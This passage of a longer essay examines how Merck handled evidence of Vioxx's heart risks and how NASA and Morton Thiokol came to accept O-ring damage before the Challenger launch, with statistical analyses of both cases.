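The *New England Journal of Medicine* published the VIGOR paper in November 2000. Berman, in *How Vioxx Exposed Conflicts of Interest at the Food and Drug Administration*, points out that the paper reported stomach and heart risks in opposite directions. It gave the stomach risk on Vioxx relative to naproxen, which was 0.5, but the heart attack risk on naproxen relative to Vioxx, which was 0.2. Both numbers looked small and reassuring to a hurried reader, although the second meant that heart attacks were several times as common on Vioxx. The paper also gave percentages instead of the number of heart attacks. The journal later sold 929,000 reprints,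 mostly to Merck.

The paper also left out three of the 20 heart attacks. Merck had set an earlier cut-off date for heart events than for stomach events, and these three came after the heart cut-off. Including them raises the risk ratio from 4.25 to 5. In December 2005 the journal's editors announced in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that the paper contained inaccurate data.

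Mayer replied that Merck had presented the later data at a public FDA meeting in February 2001 and that one of the editors had known about them since August 2001. Two of Krumholz's co-authors answered that the editor had not known that Merck already had the data before the paper came out. Either way, the omission made less difference to the central argument than the publicity suggests. Even with 17 heart attacks instead of 20, naproxen would have had to prevent 76 per cent of heart attacks to explain the difference.

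Merck's handling of the Alzheimer's trials is harder to excuse. These trials tested whether Vioxx could prevent or slow the disease, and they compared it with a placebo, so naproxen could not confuse the result. Merck's internal analysis of April 2001 showed the excess deaths that the company did not disclose to the FDA. It counted all patients in their originally assigned groups, even if they had stopped taking the tablets, which is the standard way to keep a comparison fair. Psaty and Kronmal (2008) compared this analysis with the two published papers. According to the summary of their findings in *Reporting bias in medical research*, both papers gave figures for deaths without testing whether the difference was significant, and both called the drug "well tolerated".

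### When should a signal count?

Merck could have checked the naproxen explanation years earlier without running a new trial. It had already compared Vioxx with a placebo in many smaller studies, where naproxen could not explain a higher rate of heart attacks on Vioxx. Joseph Ross and colleagues made this comparison in 2009, as MDedge's *Was Rofecoxib CV Risk Evident in 2001?* reported. By then, lawsuits had revealed data from six trials that Merck had never published. Ross's group pooled the records of 20,152 people in 30 placebo-controlled trials and calculated what the full data would have shown at four dates. They counted deaths from any cause together with heart attacks, strokes and other clotting events.

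| Data up to | Rate on Vioxx ÷ rate on placebo | 95 per cent interval | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2000 | 2.18 | 0.93 to 5.81 | 0.07 |
| June 2001 | 1.35 | 1.00 to 1.96 | 0.05 |
| April 2002 | 1.39 | 1.07 to 1.80 | 0.02 |
| September 2004 | 1.43 | 1.16 to 1.76 | below 0.001 |

The interval is, roughly, the range of true ratios that fit the data. If it includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect. The P value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the drug had no effect. Researchers conventionally call a result significant when P is below 0.05.

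The data in December 2000 were consistent with anything from a slight protective effect to a nearly sixfold increase in risk, so they could not establish that Vioxx was either harmful or safe. They should have favoured Merck if naproxen's protective effect fully explained the VIGOR result. Together with VIGOR and the prostacyclin study, they would have justified a prominent warning, advice to keep heart patients off the drug, and a proper trial of the heart risk.

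By June 2001 the estimated risk had fallen from more than double that on placebo to 35 per cent higher, and the lower end of the confidence interval was exactly 1, meaning no effect. Waiting was easiest to defend at this point, because a false alarm often shrinks in this way as more data come in. The April 2002 data should have ended the hope of a false alarm, because the estimate was then 39 per cent and the interval no longer included 1. An honest label could still have called the size of the risk uncertain, but there was now enough evidence against placebo to tell doctors that the drug probably caused harm, and to restrict it to people with a strong reason to need it.

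The estimate changed little between June 2001 and September 2004, rising from 35 to 43 per cent. Waiting had mostly narrowed the confidence interval around it.

It may be unfair to judge Merck by these figures. Merck told MDedge that the analysis "used flawed methods and reached incorrect conclusions". Ross and his colleagues also already knew that Vioxx had proved harmful, and testing data repeatedly as they accumulate raises the chance of a false alarm. A harmless drug will set one off one time in twenty with a single test at the 5 per cent level, but about one time in eight with four evenly spaced tests. An analyst watching Vioxx in real time would therefore have needed a stricter threshold than 0.05, which the June 2001 result would not have met.

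Jüni and colleagues reached a similar verdict using published trials and FDA files rather than documents from the lawsuits. They counted only heart attacks. By the end of 2000, 52 patients in the trials had had one, and the risk on Vioxx was 2.3 times that in the comparison groups (interval 1.22 to 4.33). VIGOR must have supplied a large share of those cases, so this evidence was only partly independent of it. They also checked whether the risk depended on the comparison drug. If naproxen explained the difference, the risk on Vioxx should have been higher than on naproxen but not higher than on placebo. They found little sign of this pattern, though with so few heart attacks they could have missed it. They concluded that Merck should have withdrawn the drug several years earlier, and asked why neither the company nor regulators had kept a running total.

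A significance test measures evidence, but deciding whether to act also requires considering the harm each mistake would do. A strong FDA warning on a safe drug would have sent some patients back to painkillers that upset their stomachs, while failing to warn about a dangerous one meant heart attacks. Britain's medicines regulator has estimated that COX-2 drugs cause about three extra heart attacks, strokes and similar events per 1,000 patients a year. More than two million people were taking Vioxx when Merck withdrew it, so at that rate each year of waiting led to about 6,000 such events.

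It therefore makes sense to warn about a drug on weaker evidence than would justify withdrawing it. Waiting for P to fall below 0.05 before doing anything puts the whole burden of proof on those who say the drug is dangerous, while people continue to take it.

### The FDA and the label

The FDA had its own doubts about Merck's naproxen explanation. Shari Targum, one of its medical officers, noted that nobody had tested the drug's supposed protective effect in a placebo-controlled trial. On 8 February 2001, the agency put VIGOR before a committee of outside experts, where Merck's explanation received some support. Steven Nissen, a cardiologist from the Cleveland Clinic, compared the result with recent figures for aspirin and said the data suggested a protective effect of naproxen "at least in part". But that August, he and two colleagues published a paper that urged caution with both Vioxx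 and Celebrex.

Berman harshly criticizes the committee. By his count, seven of its ten invited experts, including Nissen, had some interest in the companies concerned, and the committee asked for no further study of the risk. But it did recommend that the FDA tell doctors about the heart attacks.

Doctors had to wait another 14 months for a new label. At the time, the FDA could not order one without agreeing on the wording with the manufacturer. *The Marketing of Vioxx to Physicians* (Waxman, 2005), a Democratic congressman's memo based on 20,000 pages of Merck's documents and the FDA's files, describes the negotiations. In October 2001 the FDA proposed a label that would warn doctors to use Vioxx with caution in patients at risk of heart attack and state that the risk in VIGOR had been five times higher. Scolnick agreed with a colleague that the text was ugly ("ugly cubed") and called the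 regulators "bastards", words he later told a court he regretted.

Merck resisted the FDA's proposals for about six months. The April 2002 label mentioned the VIGOR heart attacks, but under "precautions", a milder heading than "warnings". It left out a graph the FDA had wanted, which showed the gap between the drugs widening over time, and described the significance of the heart findings as "unknown".

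Merck also got the label to cite two Alzheimer's trials as showing no increase in heart and clotting events. These were apparently the same two trials in which Merck's analysts had counted the extra deaths a year earlier.

### Selling against Celebrex

Vioxx and Celebrex had reached the market within months of each other, and Merck's sales targets focused on beating Celebrex. In April 2000, weeks after the VIGOR result, Merck offered its representatives a $2,000 bonus each time Vioxx reached a set market share. Rival salespeople were already telling doctors that Vioxx caused more heart attacks than Celebrex. In a memo that July, a manager told the sales force to stop defending Vioxx and promote its effectiveness, and later campaigns had names like "Project Offense".

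Merck gave its representatives a "Cardiovascular Card" for doctors who asked about the heart. According to the card, patients on Vioxx were 8 times less likely to die of heart attacks and strokes than patients on older painkillers. The figures came from trials before the drug's approval, in which fewer than 300 patients had taken the VIGOR dose for more than six months. The card did not mention VIGOR. It listed a death rate of zero on placebo, which usually means that there were too few deaths to compare. An FDA reviewer told congressional staff that it would be "ridiculous" to show doctors such comparisons.

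The day after the experts' meeting of February 2001, Merck told its sales representatives not to bring up VIGOR. If a doctor asked, they were to say they could not discuss the trial because it was not in the label, although FDA rules allowed them to discuss safety concerns. The reply also gave them a reason to say nothing for as long as Merck and the FDA argued over the label. In 2003, after the new label had come out, a study funded by Merck linked Vioxx to more heart attacks than Celebrex. Merck told the representatives to point to the label's statement that the significance was "unknown".

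That is the clearest case of reframing in Merck's files. The uncertainty in the data should have been a reason for caution, but Merck used it to answer doctors who were being cautious.

Waxman wrote for his own party's members. He had no papers from Merck's competitors, so he could not say whether Merck behaved worse than they did. Mayer denied that the company had trained its staff to avoid questions. That denial is hard to reconcile with a training document called "Dodge Ball Vioxx", which California Healthline also describes. The document lists doctors' questions about safety and gives "DODGE!" as the correct response.

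Merck also put pressure on some of its critics. Gurkirpal Singh, a Stanford specialist, had been an important spokesman for Vioxx, and NPR (2005) found documents in which Merck planned to recruit him. When his repeated requests for the heart data failed, he added a slide to his talks that showed a man hiding under a blanket. Merck cancelled several of the talks. In Spain, it sued Joan-Ramon Laporte, who had edited a publication that raised safety concerns, and lost. Merck was treating criticism as a sales problem even before the VIGOR trial produced the evidence that made the criticism serious. Moynihan (2009), in *Court hears how drug giant Merck tried to “neutralise” and “discredit” doctors*, reports emails about a list of "problem" physicians which dated from 1999, before VIGOR had any results.

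### Withdrawal

In APPROVe, the trial that led Merck to withdraw Vioxx, the company tested the drug against a placebo to see whether it stopped precancerous bowel polyps from coming back. According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Still feeling the Vioxx pain*, 46 patients on Vioxx had serious clotting events such as heart attacks, compared with 26 on placebo, and the gap appeared only after 18 months. The safety board advised Merck to stop the trial, and Merck withdrew the drug worldwide on 30 September 2004.

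Two weeks later Merck still attributed the VIGOR result to naproxen, according to Pink Sheet's *Merck’s “VIGORous” Defense Of Vioxx*. That explanation could hold even if Vioxx caused harm after 18 months of use. VIGOR had lasted only about nine months, so if the harm never began sooner than 18 months, something else must have caused the difference in VIGOR.

Estimates of the harm vary widely. David Graham of the FDA told the Senate that between 88,000 and 139,000 Americans had suffered a heart attack or stroke because of Vioxx, and that 30 to 40 per cent of them had probably died, which would be roughly 26,000 to 56,000 deaths. *Why we need easy access to all data from all clinical trials* gives a similar number of heart attacks but only about 10,000 deaths. *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib* suggests that there may have been 1.3 million extra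 events worldwide, based on multiplying the excess in the APPROVe trial by the 80 million people who had taken the drug. This is probably too high, because many of those people took it for much less time than the trial patients.

All such figures also depend on what patients would have taken instead. Alan Silman, a rheumatologist who sat on VIGOR's safety board, argues that the trial might have shown no difference in heart problems if it had compared Vioxx with diclofenac, another common painkiller.

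Vioxx brought in about $11 billion in revenue, and by 2014 litigation had reportedly cost Merck nearly $6 billion, including $950 million in a 2011 settlement with the US government. According to the Department of Justice's *Merck Plea*, the company agreed to plead guilty to a misdemeanour for selling a misbranded drug. The charge concerned the promotion of Vioxx for rheumatoid arthritis before the FDA had approved that use, so the plea is not an admission that Merck hid the heart risk. The British regulator investigated whether Merck had withheld data and found too little evidence to prosecute.

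### Merck's reply

Merck's board asked six outside directors to investigate the affair, and they hired John Martin, a former federal judge. His team at the law firm Debevoise & Plimpton took 20 months, charged $21 million and wrote a 1,700-page report. The team found "no basis" for the claim that senior managers had knowingly put patients at risk to protect profits. Pharmaceutical Executive's *'Merck Did Nothing Wrong,' Martin Report says* (2006) summarises the team's view that Merck's researchers had been wrong about why patients on Vioxx had more heart problems, but had never set out to conceal the danger.

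Martin's team did criticise Merck's press releases and sales materials for not being clear enough about the drug's effects on the heart, according to FDAnews' *Vioxx Report Clears Merck of Ignoring Risks, but Slams "Poor Judgment"*. The team also described a marketing employee's list of "36 Physicians to Neutralize", with notes on how to win some of them over, such as "show me the money". They found no evidence that senior managers had encouraged this. These criticisms are hard to reconcile with Merck's published letter by Heinley, which had claimed about ten weeks earlier that the marketing was balanced and accurate.

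Martin defended the report's independence by telling reporters that its size was evidence that his team had not simply accepted the scientists' word, according to Claims Journal (2006). Jay Gould, a securities lawyer with no part in the litigation, was unimpressed, saying of lawyers, "We're not paid to be impartial" (Los Angeles Times, *Merck-Funded Study Backs It on Vioxx Issue*).

The critics had been paid too. Krumholz and his three co-authors disclosed that they had worked as consultants for people suing Merck, and Mayer wrote that Krumholz and his assistants would receive about $300,000. Ross and his co-authors also were or had been plaintiffs' consultants. Mayer added that Merck had won more than two-thirds of the cases that juries had decided by early 2007.

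These objections most weaken claims that depend on the critics' interpretation of someone's intent. For instance, two of Krumholz's co-authors allege that Merck removed 21 diagnoses from the list of heart events for review while VIGOR was running, and backdated the change. That would be damning if true, but settling it would require the original documents and Merck's answer.

The objections do little to weaken the rest of the evidence. Nobody disputes that there were 20 heart attacks on Vioxx and 4 on naproxen, a ratio of five to one. APPROVe was Merck's own trial, the instructions to the sales force are in Merck's bulletins, and the company's analysts counted the deaths in the Alzheimer's trials. Martin's team, whom Merck paid, accepted that the naproxen explanation was a mistake.

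The documents do not establish that Merck's leaders privately believed Vioxx was dangerous while they sold it, as the tobacco executives believed of cigarettes. Scolnick's email comes closest, but it records only what he thought that month. Krumholz, who had read the company's emails as a witness against it, told The Pharmaceutical Journal ten years after the withdrawal that "people believed in the drug" and that he had found nobody in the emails who seemed out to harm patients.

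## Accepting a known fault by degrees: NASA, Morton Thiokol and Challenger

Unlike Merck, which had one alarming result to explain, NASA and its booster contractor, Morton Thiokol, had a series of smaller ones over eight years and explained each as it came. By 1985 hot gas was reaching at least one rubber seal on most flights, and the people in charge had come to expect it.

### The joint and its two O-rings

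Each booster was a steel tube about 12 feet across, which Thiokol shipped in four main segments. Workers stacked the segments at the launch site, so engineers called the three connections between them field joints. At a field joint, the rim of one segment (the tang) slid into a U-shaped channel (the clevis) on the rim of the next. Two rubber O-rings, each about a quarter of an inch thick, ran around the joint and sealed the gap between the steel surfaces. Putty packed between the segments was supposed to keep the flame off the rubber. Another joint, also with two O-rings, held the nozzle at the bottom.

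When the motor lit, the rising pressure pushed on the putty, and the air trapped behind it drove the primary O-ring into the gap. If the primary failed to seal, the gas was supposed to push the secondary O-ring into place in the same way. All this had to happen in well under a second.

Thiokol had adapted the design from the Air Force's Titan III rocket, which had one O-ring per joint and an excellent record. Thiokol had to lengthen the tang to make room for a second O-ring, which seemed to add safety, but the longer tang bent more easily under pressure.

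### From design fault to accepted risk, 1977 to 1983

In the 1977 test, engineers filled a booster case with water and raised the pressure to about one and a half times that of a firing motor. The tang and clevis bent away from each other, which engineers called joint rotation, and the gap at the primary O-ring opened by as much as 0.052 inch. Joint rotation most threatened the secondary O-ring, the backup, because an O-ring that has lost contact with the steel may not seal.

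According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident's *An Accident Rooted in History*, Leon Ray, the Marshall engineer who wrote the 1977 report, wanted Thiokol to redesign the tang. In January 1978 his branch chief, John Miller, signed a memo Ray had drafted, which described a proper seal as "mandatory" to prevent hot gas leaks and catastrophic failure. A year later they wrote again, calling Thiokol's position on the joint "completely unacceptable" and citing tests in which the secondary O-ring had come fully off its sealing surface. The Commission found no reply to Miller, and Thiokol apparently never received either memo.

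In February 1979 Ray took the test data to two O-ring manufacturers. Staff at one told him that the gap was larger than any they had experience with and that NASA should consider a different type of seal.

NASA settled for larger O-rings and thicker shims, the metal strips that tightened the joint. In November 1980 it put the joint on its list of critical items as "1R", which meant that a failure could destroy the shuttle but a backup existed. Yet according to the same entry, nobody knew whether the backup would seal once the pressure had passed 40 per cent of its maximum.

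Hot gas first reached an O-ring on the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, and eroded it by 0.053 inch, about a fifth of the way through. The damaged ring was a primary O-ring in a field joint, and engineers never found deeper erosion in that type of joint on any booster they recovered. But nobody reported the damage at the top-level review before the third flight, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system.

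In December 1982, after more tests, Marshall's managers accepted what Ray had argued since 1977 and removed the R from the joint's 1R rating. NASA's design rules required most of the shuttle's systems to survive any single failure, and the joint no longer met them. NASA could have redesigned the joint, but in March 1983, a week before the sixth flight, it waived the rule instead. Michael Weeks, the headquarters official who signed the waiver, told the Commission that people in the programme considered the booster "one of the least worrisome things we had".

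Removing the R did not change what people believed about the backup seal. Glynn Lunney, who had approved the waiver as programme manager, testified that he still expected both seals to work except in rare cases where the dimensions of all the parts were off in the wrong direction. Some documents at Thiokol and Marshall still carried the 1R label long afterwards.

### How damage became normal

Vaughan describes the process as a cycle in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). Engineers find something the design did not predict and treat it as a possible danger. They analyse it, conclude that the risk is acceptable, and fly. The accepted damage then becomes the baseline for judging the next flight, so only worse damage counts as a surprise.

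| Step | Tenth flight, 3 February 1984 | Fifteenth flight, 24 January 1985 |
|---|---|---|
| Anomaly appears | Gas chars a primary O-ring in a field joint, up to 0.050 inch deep | At 53°F, the coldest launch so far, gas gets past the primary O-rings in two field joints and heats a secondary one |
| Engineers analyse it | Thiokol calculates that erosion cannot exceed 0.090 inch, and a damaged ring seals in the laboratory at 0.095 | Thiokol reviews all past damage and concludes that cold made the leak more likely |
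| Managers accept it | Marshall records that it is "not a constraint to future launches" | Thiokol calls the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
| New baseline | Some erosion is normal | Some gas past the primary O-ring is normal too |

Thiokol's analysis after the cold launch was its most detailed yet. Mulloy, who managed the booster project at Marshall, had ordered a recap of every earlier incident, and he presented an 18-page version at the next level of review. For the top-level review on 21 February 1985, the 18 pages became a single chart. It left out temperature and listed the risk as acceptable partly because of "redundancy", which NASA had formally stopped relying on more than two years earlier.

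Competent engineers go through the same steps when they are learning how a new machine behaves. Any new machine produces surprises, most of them harmless, and an agency that grounded its fleet for every one would never fly. So the cycle alone is not enough to tell learning from normalization. A better test is whether the engineers know what causes the anomaly and whether their predictions about it prove correct.

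Thiokol knew part of the cause. Jets of gas were burning through small holes in the putty and striking the O-ring. Many of these holes came from the leak test, in which technicians pumped air between the two O-rings before a flight to check the seal. NASA had raised the test pressure because putty could hide a faulty ring at low pressure, but air at higher pressure blew more holes. The nozzle joints were damaged on 12 per cent of flights when the test pressure was 50 pounds per square inch, 56 per cent at 100 and 88 per cent at 200. Both organisations knew this. Raising the pressure involved a trade-off, since an undetected faulty ring might be worse than a scorched good one, but it meant that NASA was causing more of the damage it kept declaring tolerable.

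The predictions held until the spring of 1985.

### A safety factor of three

Managers defended the erosion by pointing to the rubber that was left. Gas had burned about a third of the way to the centre of the O-ring, and in tests the ring failed only when engineers cut all the way to the centre. Managers called this a safety factor of three. Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Commission, objected to the term in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He used the example of a bridge built to carry three times its expected load. If an ordinary load cracks a beam a third of the way through, the bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

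Feynman's objection applies to the O-rings because their designers had not planned for any erosion and nobody could say why it varied so much from one joint to another. It does not apply to parts that are meant to wear, such as aircraft tyres. A tyre loses rubber at every landing, but nobody grounds the plane for that, because the tyre's makers expected the wear and know how fast it happens.

The size of the margin also depended on which numbers a manager chose to compare. In 1984 Thiokol compared the worst erosion it thought possible, 0.090 inch, with the depth at which a damaged ring had still sealed, 0.095 inch, which gave a margin of about 5 per cent. In later tests a ring sealed with 0.125 inch missing. Mulloy told the Commission that the margin was "a factor of two and a half", which he got by dividing 0.125 by 0.053, the worst erosion actually seen in a field joint.

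Engineers predicted maximum erosion with a formula fitted to test data on a similar material. Feynman noticed that some data points were twice the fitted curve and others half of it, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would not have been surprising. Thiokol later lowered its worst-case estimate to 0.070 inch. Double that is 0.140 inch, deeper than any cut a ring had survived in the tests.

### The launch constraint and its six waivers

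The seventeenth flight took off on 29 April 1985. When Thiokol took apart one of its nozzle joints in June, engineers found that the primary O-ring had never sealed and had lost 0.171 inch of rubber, nearly twice what Thiokol had called the maximum erosion. The secondary O-ring had held, but gas had eroded it by 0.032 inch.

In July Mulloy placed a launch constraint on the shuttle. Under Marshall's rules, a constraint stayed in place until engineers had solved the problem or had good enough reason to believe it would not recur on the next flight. Mulloy then waived the constraint for six flights in a row.

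Technicians had tested the failed joint for leaks at 100 pounds per square inch, which was low enough for putty to hide a ring that wasn't sealing. They now tested every nozzle joint at 200, so Mulloy argued that a ring that passed would seal. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the Commission, asked him why the failure had not cast doubt on the field joints as well, since the case for both rested on similar analysis. Mulloy answered that technicians were already testing the field joints at the higher pressure. That addressed the suspected cause of this failure, but not the possibility that cold or joint rotation could stop a ring from sealing.

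NASA required Marshall to report such constraints to the shuttle programme's managers in Houston, who apparently never heard of this one. The Commission found no mention of the constraint or its waivers in any readiness briefing.

Work on the problem continued. Roger Boisjoly, a seal specialist at Thiokol, warned his vice-president on 31 July that a similar failure in a field joint could be "a catastrophe of the highest order". In August managers from Thiokol and Marshall reviewed the whole history of the damage at NASA headquarters. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" and recommended speeding up the repair, but advised that it was safe to keep flying. Thiokol set up a task force and proposed 43 designs for the field joint alone. In October Robert Ebeling, one of the managers involved, opened a report with the word "HELP!" because only eight or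 ten engineers were giving the work their full support.

In December Marshall asked Thiokol to help clear old problems from its tracking system. Brian Russell of Thiokol drafted a request to close the O-ring entries, although his team was still looking for a solution. When the Commission's chairman, William Rogers, asked him why, he said, "Because I was asked to do it." On 23 January 1986 somebody at Marshall marked the problem closed. Mulloy later called that a clerical error and blamed it for the constraint's absence from *Challenger*'s readiness review. (The dates fit badly, because the main review had taken place on 15 January.)

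### The night before the launch

On the afternoon of 27 January, Thiokol's engineers in Utah heard that the temperature at the launch site in Florida might fall to 18°F overnight. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F. *The Contributing Cause of The Accident*, by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, reproduces much of what the participants later said about the next ten hours.

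At 8.45 that evening, Eastern time, Thiokol, Marshall and the Kennedy Space Center began a telephone conference. Boisjoly explained that cold rubber is stiffer and would take longer to move into the gap. By then, the joint might have opened too far for the secondary O-ring to help. He compared it to pushing a brick, rather than a sponge, into a crack. After the previous year's cold flight, he had seen black soot between the O-rings. Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice-president of engineering, advised against launching below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, who ran Thiokol's booster programme, supported him.

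Marshall's managers attacked the reasoning. Somebody pointed out that gas had also got past an O-ring on the 22nd flight, at 75°F. Boisjoly replied that the soot had been much worse after the cold flight, but he couldn't quantify his concern when asked. George Hardy, a senior engineering manager at Marshall, said he was appalled by the recommendation but would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy objected that NASA had no minimum temperature for the joint and that Thiokol was inventing one on the eve of a launch. He said that with a 53-degree limit they might have to wait until April.

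Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk in private, and Thiokol muted its line for about half an hour. Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol executive present, said they had to make a management decision. Arnold Thompson, an engineer, sketched the joint on a pad for the executives, and Boisjoly showed them the photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they were not persuading them. Mason then told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Mason, Lund, Kilminster and a fourth executive, Calvin Wiggins, made the decision without the engineers.

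The conference resumed at about 11 o'clock. Kilminster read out a new recommendation to launch, which described the temperature evidence as inconclusive. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, asked if anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing.

Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative in Florida, kept arguing against the launch. He doubted anyone had qualified the whole motor even at 40°F, and he said he wouldn't want to be the one explaining the launch to a board of inquiry.

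At about 11.30 Mulloy and Reinartz telephoned Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme. They told him that rough seas might prevent ships from recovering the boosters' parachutes, but did not mention the O-rings. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore, the launch director Gene Thomas and the Kennedy director Richard Smith all testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections before the launch. Thomas said he would have stopped the launch if he had known. He said this in hindsight, after seven people had died, but it is hard to see why he would have ignored a contractor's written advice not to fly.

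Mulloy said that his own level had raised and resolved the issue, and that no launch rule had been broken. Donald Kutyna, an Air Force general on the Commission, asked him to imagine a two-hour argument with Boeing about whether an airliner's wing would fall off, and said he would at least have mentioned it to the pilot.

### Who had to prove what

Lund gave in because he could not prove that the joint would fail. He noticed only afterwards that "the roles kind of switched", as he put it, though Boisjoly had noticed it that night.

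Marshall's managers did not think they had switched anything. Hardy testified that the questions were no tougher than at many earlier reviews. He may well have been right, because Marshall routinely looked for weak points in whatever a contractor recommended. This normally made launches less likely, since contractors were usually recommending a launch, but it helped get Challenger launched when Thiokol recommended a delay on thin evidence.

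The burden of proof had also been shifting for years toward those who wanted to stop flying. In 1978 Miller and Ray asked why Thiokol should not have to meet accepted design standards. By 1985 Mulloy understood a launch constraint as a duty to check whether recent flights had changed the earlier reasons for accepting the risk. If they had not, the shuttle flew. Anyone who wanted to stop therefore needed new evidence of greater danger, and every safe landing made their case harder to make.

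Mulloy also had some evidence. O-rings had sealed in two laboratory tests at 30°F, and three full-scale motors had fired on the ground at 40 to 49°F without O-ring damage. But the laboratory tests used a scaled device instead of a real joint. Before the ground firings, technicians had also smoothed out the putty by hand, which they could not do on a booster stacked for flight.

Thiokol's best evidence about cold came from its own bench test. Engineers compressed a piece of O-ring between metal plates, moved the plates apart at roughly the speed of an opening joint, and timed how long the rubber took to regain contact. At 100°F it never lost contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes. These results showed that temperature mattered, but they did not support a limit of 53°F. The seal had to work in a fraction of a second,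 so the delay at 75°F also raised doubts about the secondary O-ring in ordinary Florida weather.

### What the flight record could have shown

Before the launch, the managers looked at temperature only for flights with O-ring damage in a field joint. There were seven such flights, at 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. These temperatures are spread fairly evenly, so nobody could have told from them that cold mattered.

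But a comparison that leaves out the undamaged flights cannot show how temperature affects the chance of damage. The Commission put them back in.

| Joint temperature at launch | Flights | Flights with field-joint damage |
|---|---|---|
| 63°F or below | 4 | 4 |
| 66°F or above | 20 | 3 |

One of the warm flights tells us nothing, because its boosters sank. That leaves 23 flights, seven of them with damage. If temperature made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the damaged seven is

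(7/23) × (6/22) × (5/21) × (4/20) ≈ 0.004

or about 1 in 250. This exaggerates the evidence a little, because the Commission drew the line between cold and warm after seeing the data.

The leak test might also explain the damage. All four cold flights came after NASA had raised the test pressure on field joints to 200 pounds per square inch, so the higher pressure may have caused the damage rather than the cold. As a rough check, the Commission's list of flights shows that among the 15 flights with the higher pressure, damage occurred on all four cold ones and on two of the 11 warm ones. If temperature made no difference, the chance of all four cold flights having damage would be about 1 in 90, so temperature still seems to matter.

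Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley took the analysis further in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle* (1989), whose introduction the University of Waterloo has used to teach students about judging a trend from part of the data. They used logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how a probability changes with some other quantity. If *p* is the probability of damage to a given primary O-ring and *T* is the joint temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the model is

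ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *bT*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds, which keeps *p* between 0 and 1 at any temperature. The 23 flights had six field joints each, for a total of 138 primary O-rings, nine of which were damaged. The best fit was *a* = 5.085 and *b* = −0.1156, so each degree of cooling raised the odds of damage by about 12 per cent.

| Joint temperature | Chance of damage to each primary O-ring | Expected number damaged out of six |
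|---|---|---|
| 75°F | 3 per cent | 0.2 |
| 60°F | 14 per cent | 0.8 |
| 53°F | 26 per cent | 1.6 |
| 31°F (*Challenger*) | 82 per cent | 4.9 |

All the earlier damaged joints had held, so Dalal and his co-authors also estimated how often damage would lead to gas escaping past both O-rings. They put the probability of a catastrophic field-joint failure at 13 per cent or more at 31°F, compared with about 2 per cent at 60°F.

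These estimates are shaky, because 31°F is 22 degrees colder than any temperature in the flight record. The shape of the model's curve at such temperatures is an assumption, and even if it is right, the usual 95 per cent confidence interval around the 82 per cent estimate runs from about 16 to 99 per cent. The analysis is strong evidence that cold made things worse, but it gives only a rough idea of how much.

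Waiting for 60°F weather would have cut the estimated risk by a factor of about six but still left it at an alarming 1 in 50 or so per launch. Feynman found that NASA's management put the risk of losing a shuttle at 1 in 100,000, while working engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. He pointed out that at the managers' figure, NASA could launch every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster*, NASA's safety assessments of the whole shuttle were all qualitative, so the managers had no calculation that could have corrected their figure.

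If Lund had had the regression that night, he would have seen that *Challenger* would probably survive. No sane person would board an airliner with a 13 per cent risk, but that risk is too low to help someone who must prove that a joint will fail. Feynman made a similar point at the hearings when he told Boisjoly that if Boisjoly had proved all six joints would fail, he would have been wrong about five of them.

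### The argument over the charts

Edward Tufte, a specialist in the display of data, blamed the engineers' charts. In *Visual Explanations* (1997), he argued that Thiokol had reached the right conclusion and had the evidence for it, but had scattered that evidence over more than a dozen pages, none of which showed damage against temperature for every flight. He drew that graph himself, ranking flights by the severity of their damage. It shows the danger at a glance, with the temperature forecast for *Challenger* far out on the cold side.

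Boisjoly and three co-authors, led by the philosopher Wade Robison, replied in *Representation and Misrepresentation* (2002). They said the engineers had not had all the temperatures that evening and had asked for such data without getting it. They also objected that Tufte had mixed two kinds of temperature, using O-ring temperatures for past flights and air temperature for the forecast. They said he had also combined erosion and escaping gas in a single score, when the escaping gas was what frightened the engineers. Gas had got past a primary O-ring in a field joint on only two flights, at 53 and 75°F, and a graph of those two points would have helped Marshall's side.

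The engineers' defence of what they did that evening is stronger than Tufte's criticism of it. They had a few hours to prepare, while Tufte had years and knew which variable to plot. But Tufte was right that the flight record held more evidence than Thiokol used. The count of damaged and undamaged flights requires no statistics or severity scores. Thiokol had named cold as a factor in February 1985, yet neither it nor NASA made that count in the next 11 months. The two organisations bear more responsibility for that failure than the engineers on the telephone, who were the only people trying to stop the launch.

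### Failed communication or followed rules

The Commission blamed the accident on a flawed decision process. It found that NASA had played down the joint problems in briefings and reports, that Marshall's managers tended to contain serious problems instead of reporting them to their superiors, and that Thiokol's managers had reversed their position to accommodate a major customer. In the Commission's view, the people at the top would probably have stopped the launch if those below had passed on what they knew.

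Vaughan thinks this puts the failure in the wrong place, because the lower-level managers had followed NASA's procedures, and the joint counted as safe to fly under those procedures.

Much of the record from before 1986 supports her. NASA's officials signed their waivers and filed them where reviewers could find them. In August 1985 Marshall and Thiokol presented the erosion history at headquarters, which people hiding a problem would be unlikely to do. Headquarters still let the flights continue, so better communication might not have helped. Even Boisjoly testified that he had been comfortable with flying under normal conditions.

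The normalization that Vaughan describes also makes the missing reports look less like concealment. Aldrich learned afterwards that the booster project had stopped classing O-ring erosion as an anomaly. NASA's system passed anomalies up for review, so once people expected erosion, they no longer passed up reports of it. Normalization therefore partly caused the communication failure that the Commission found.

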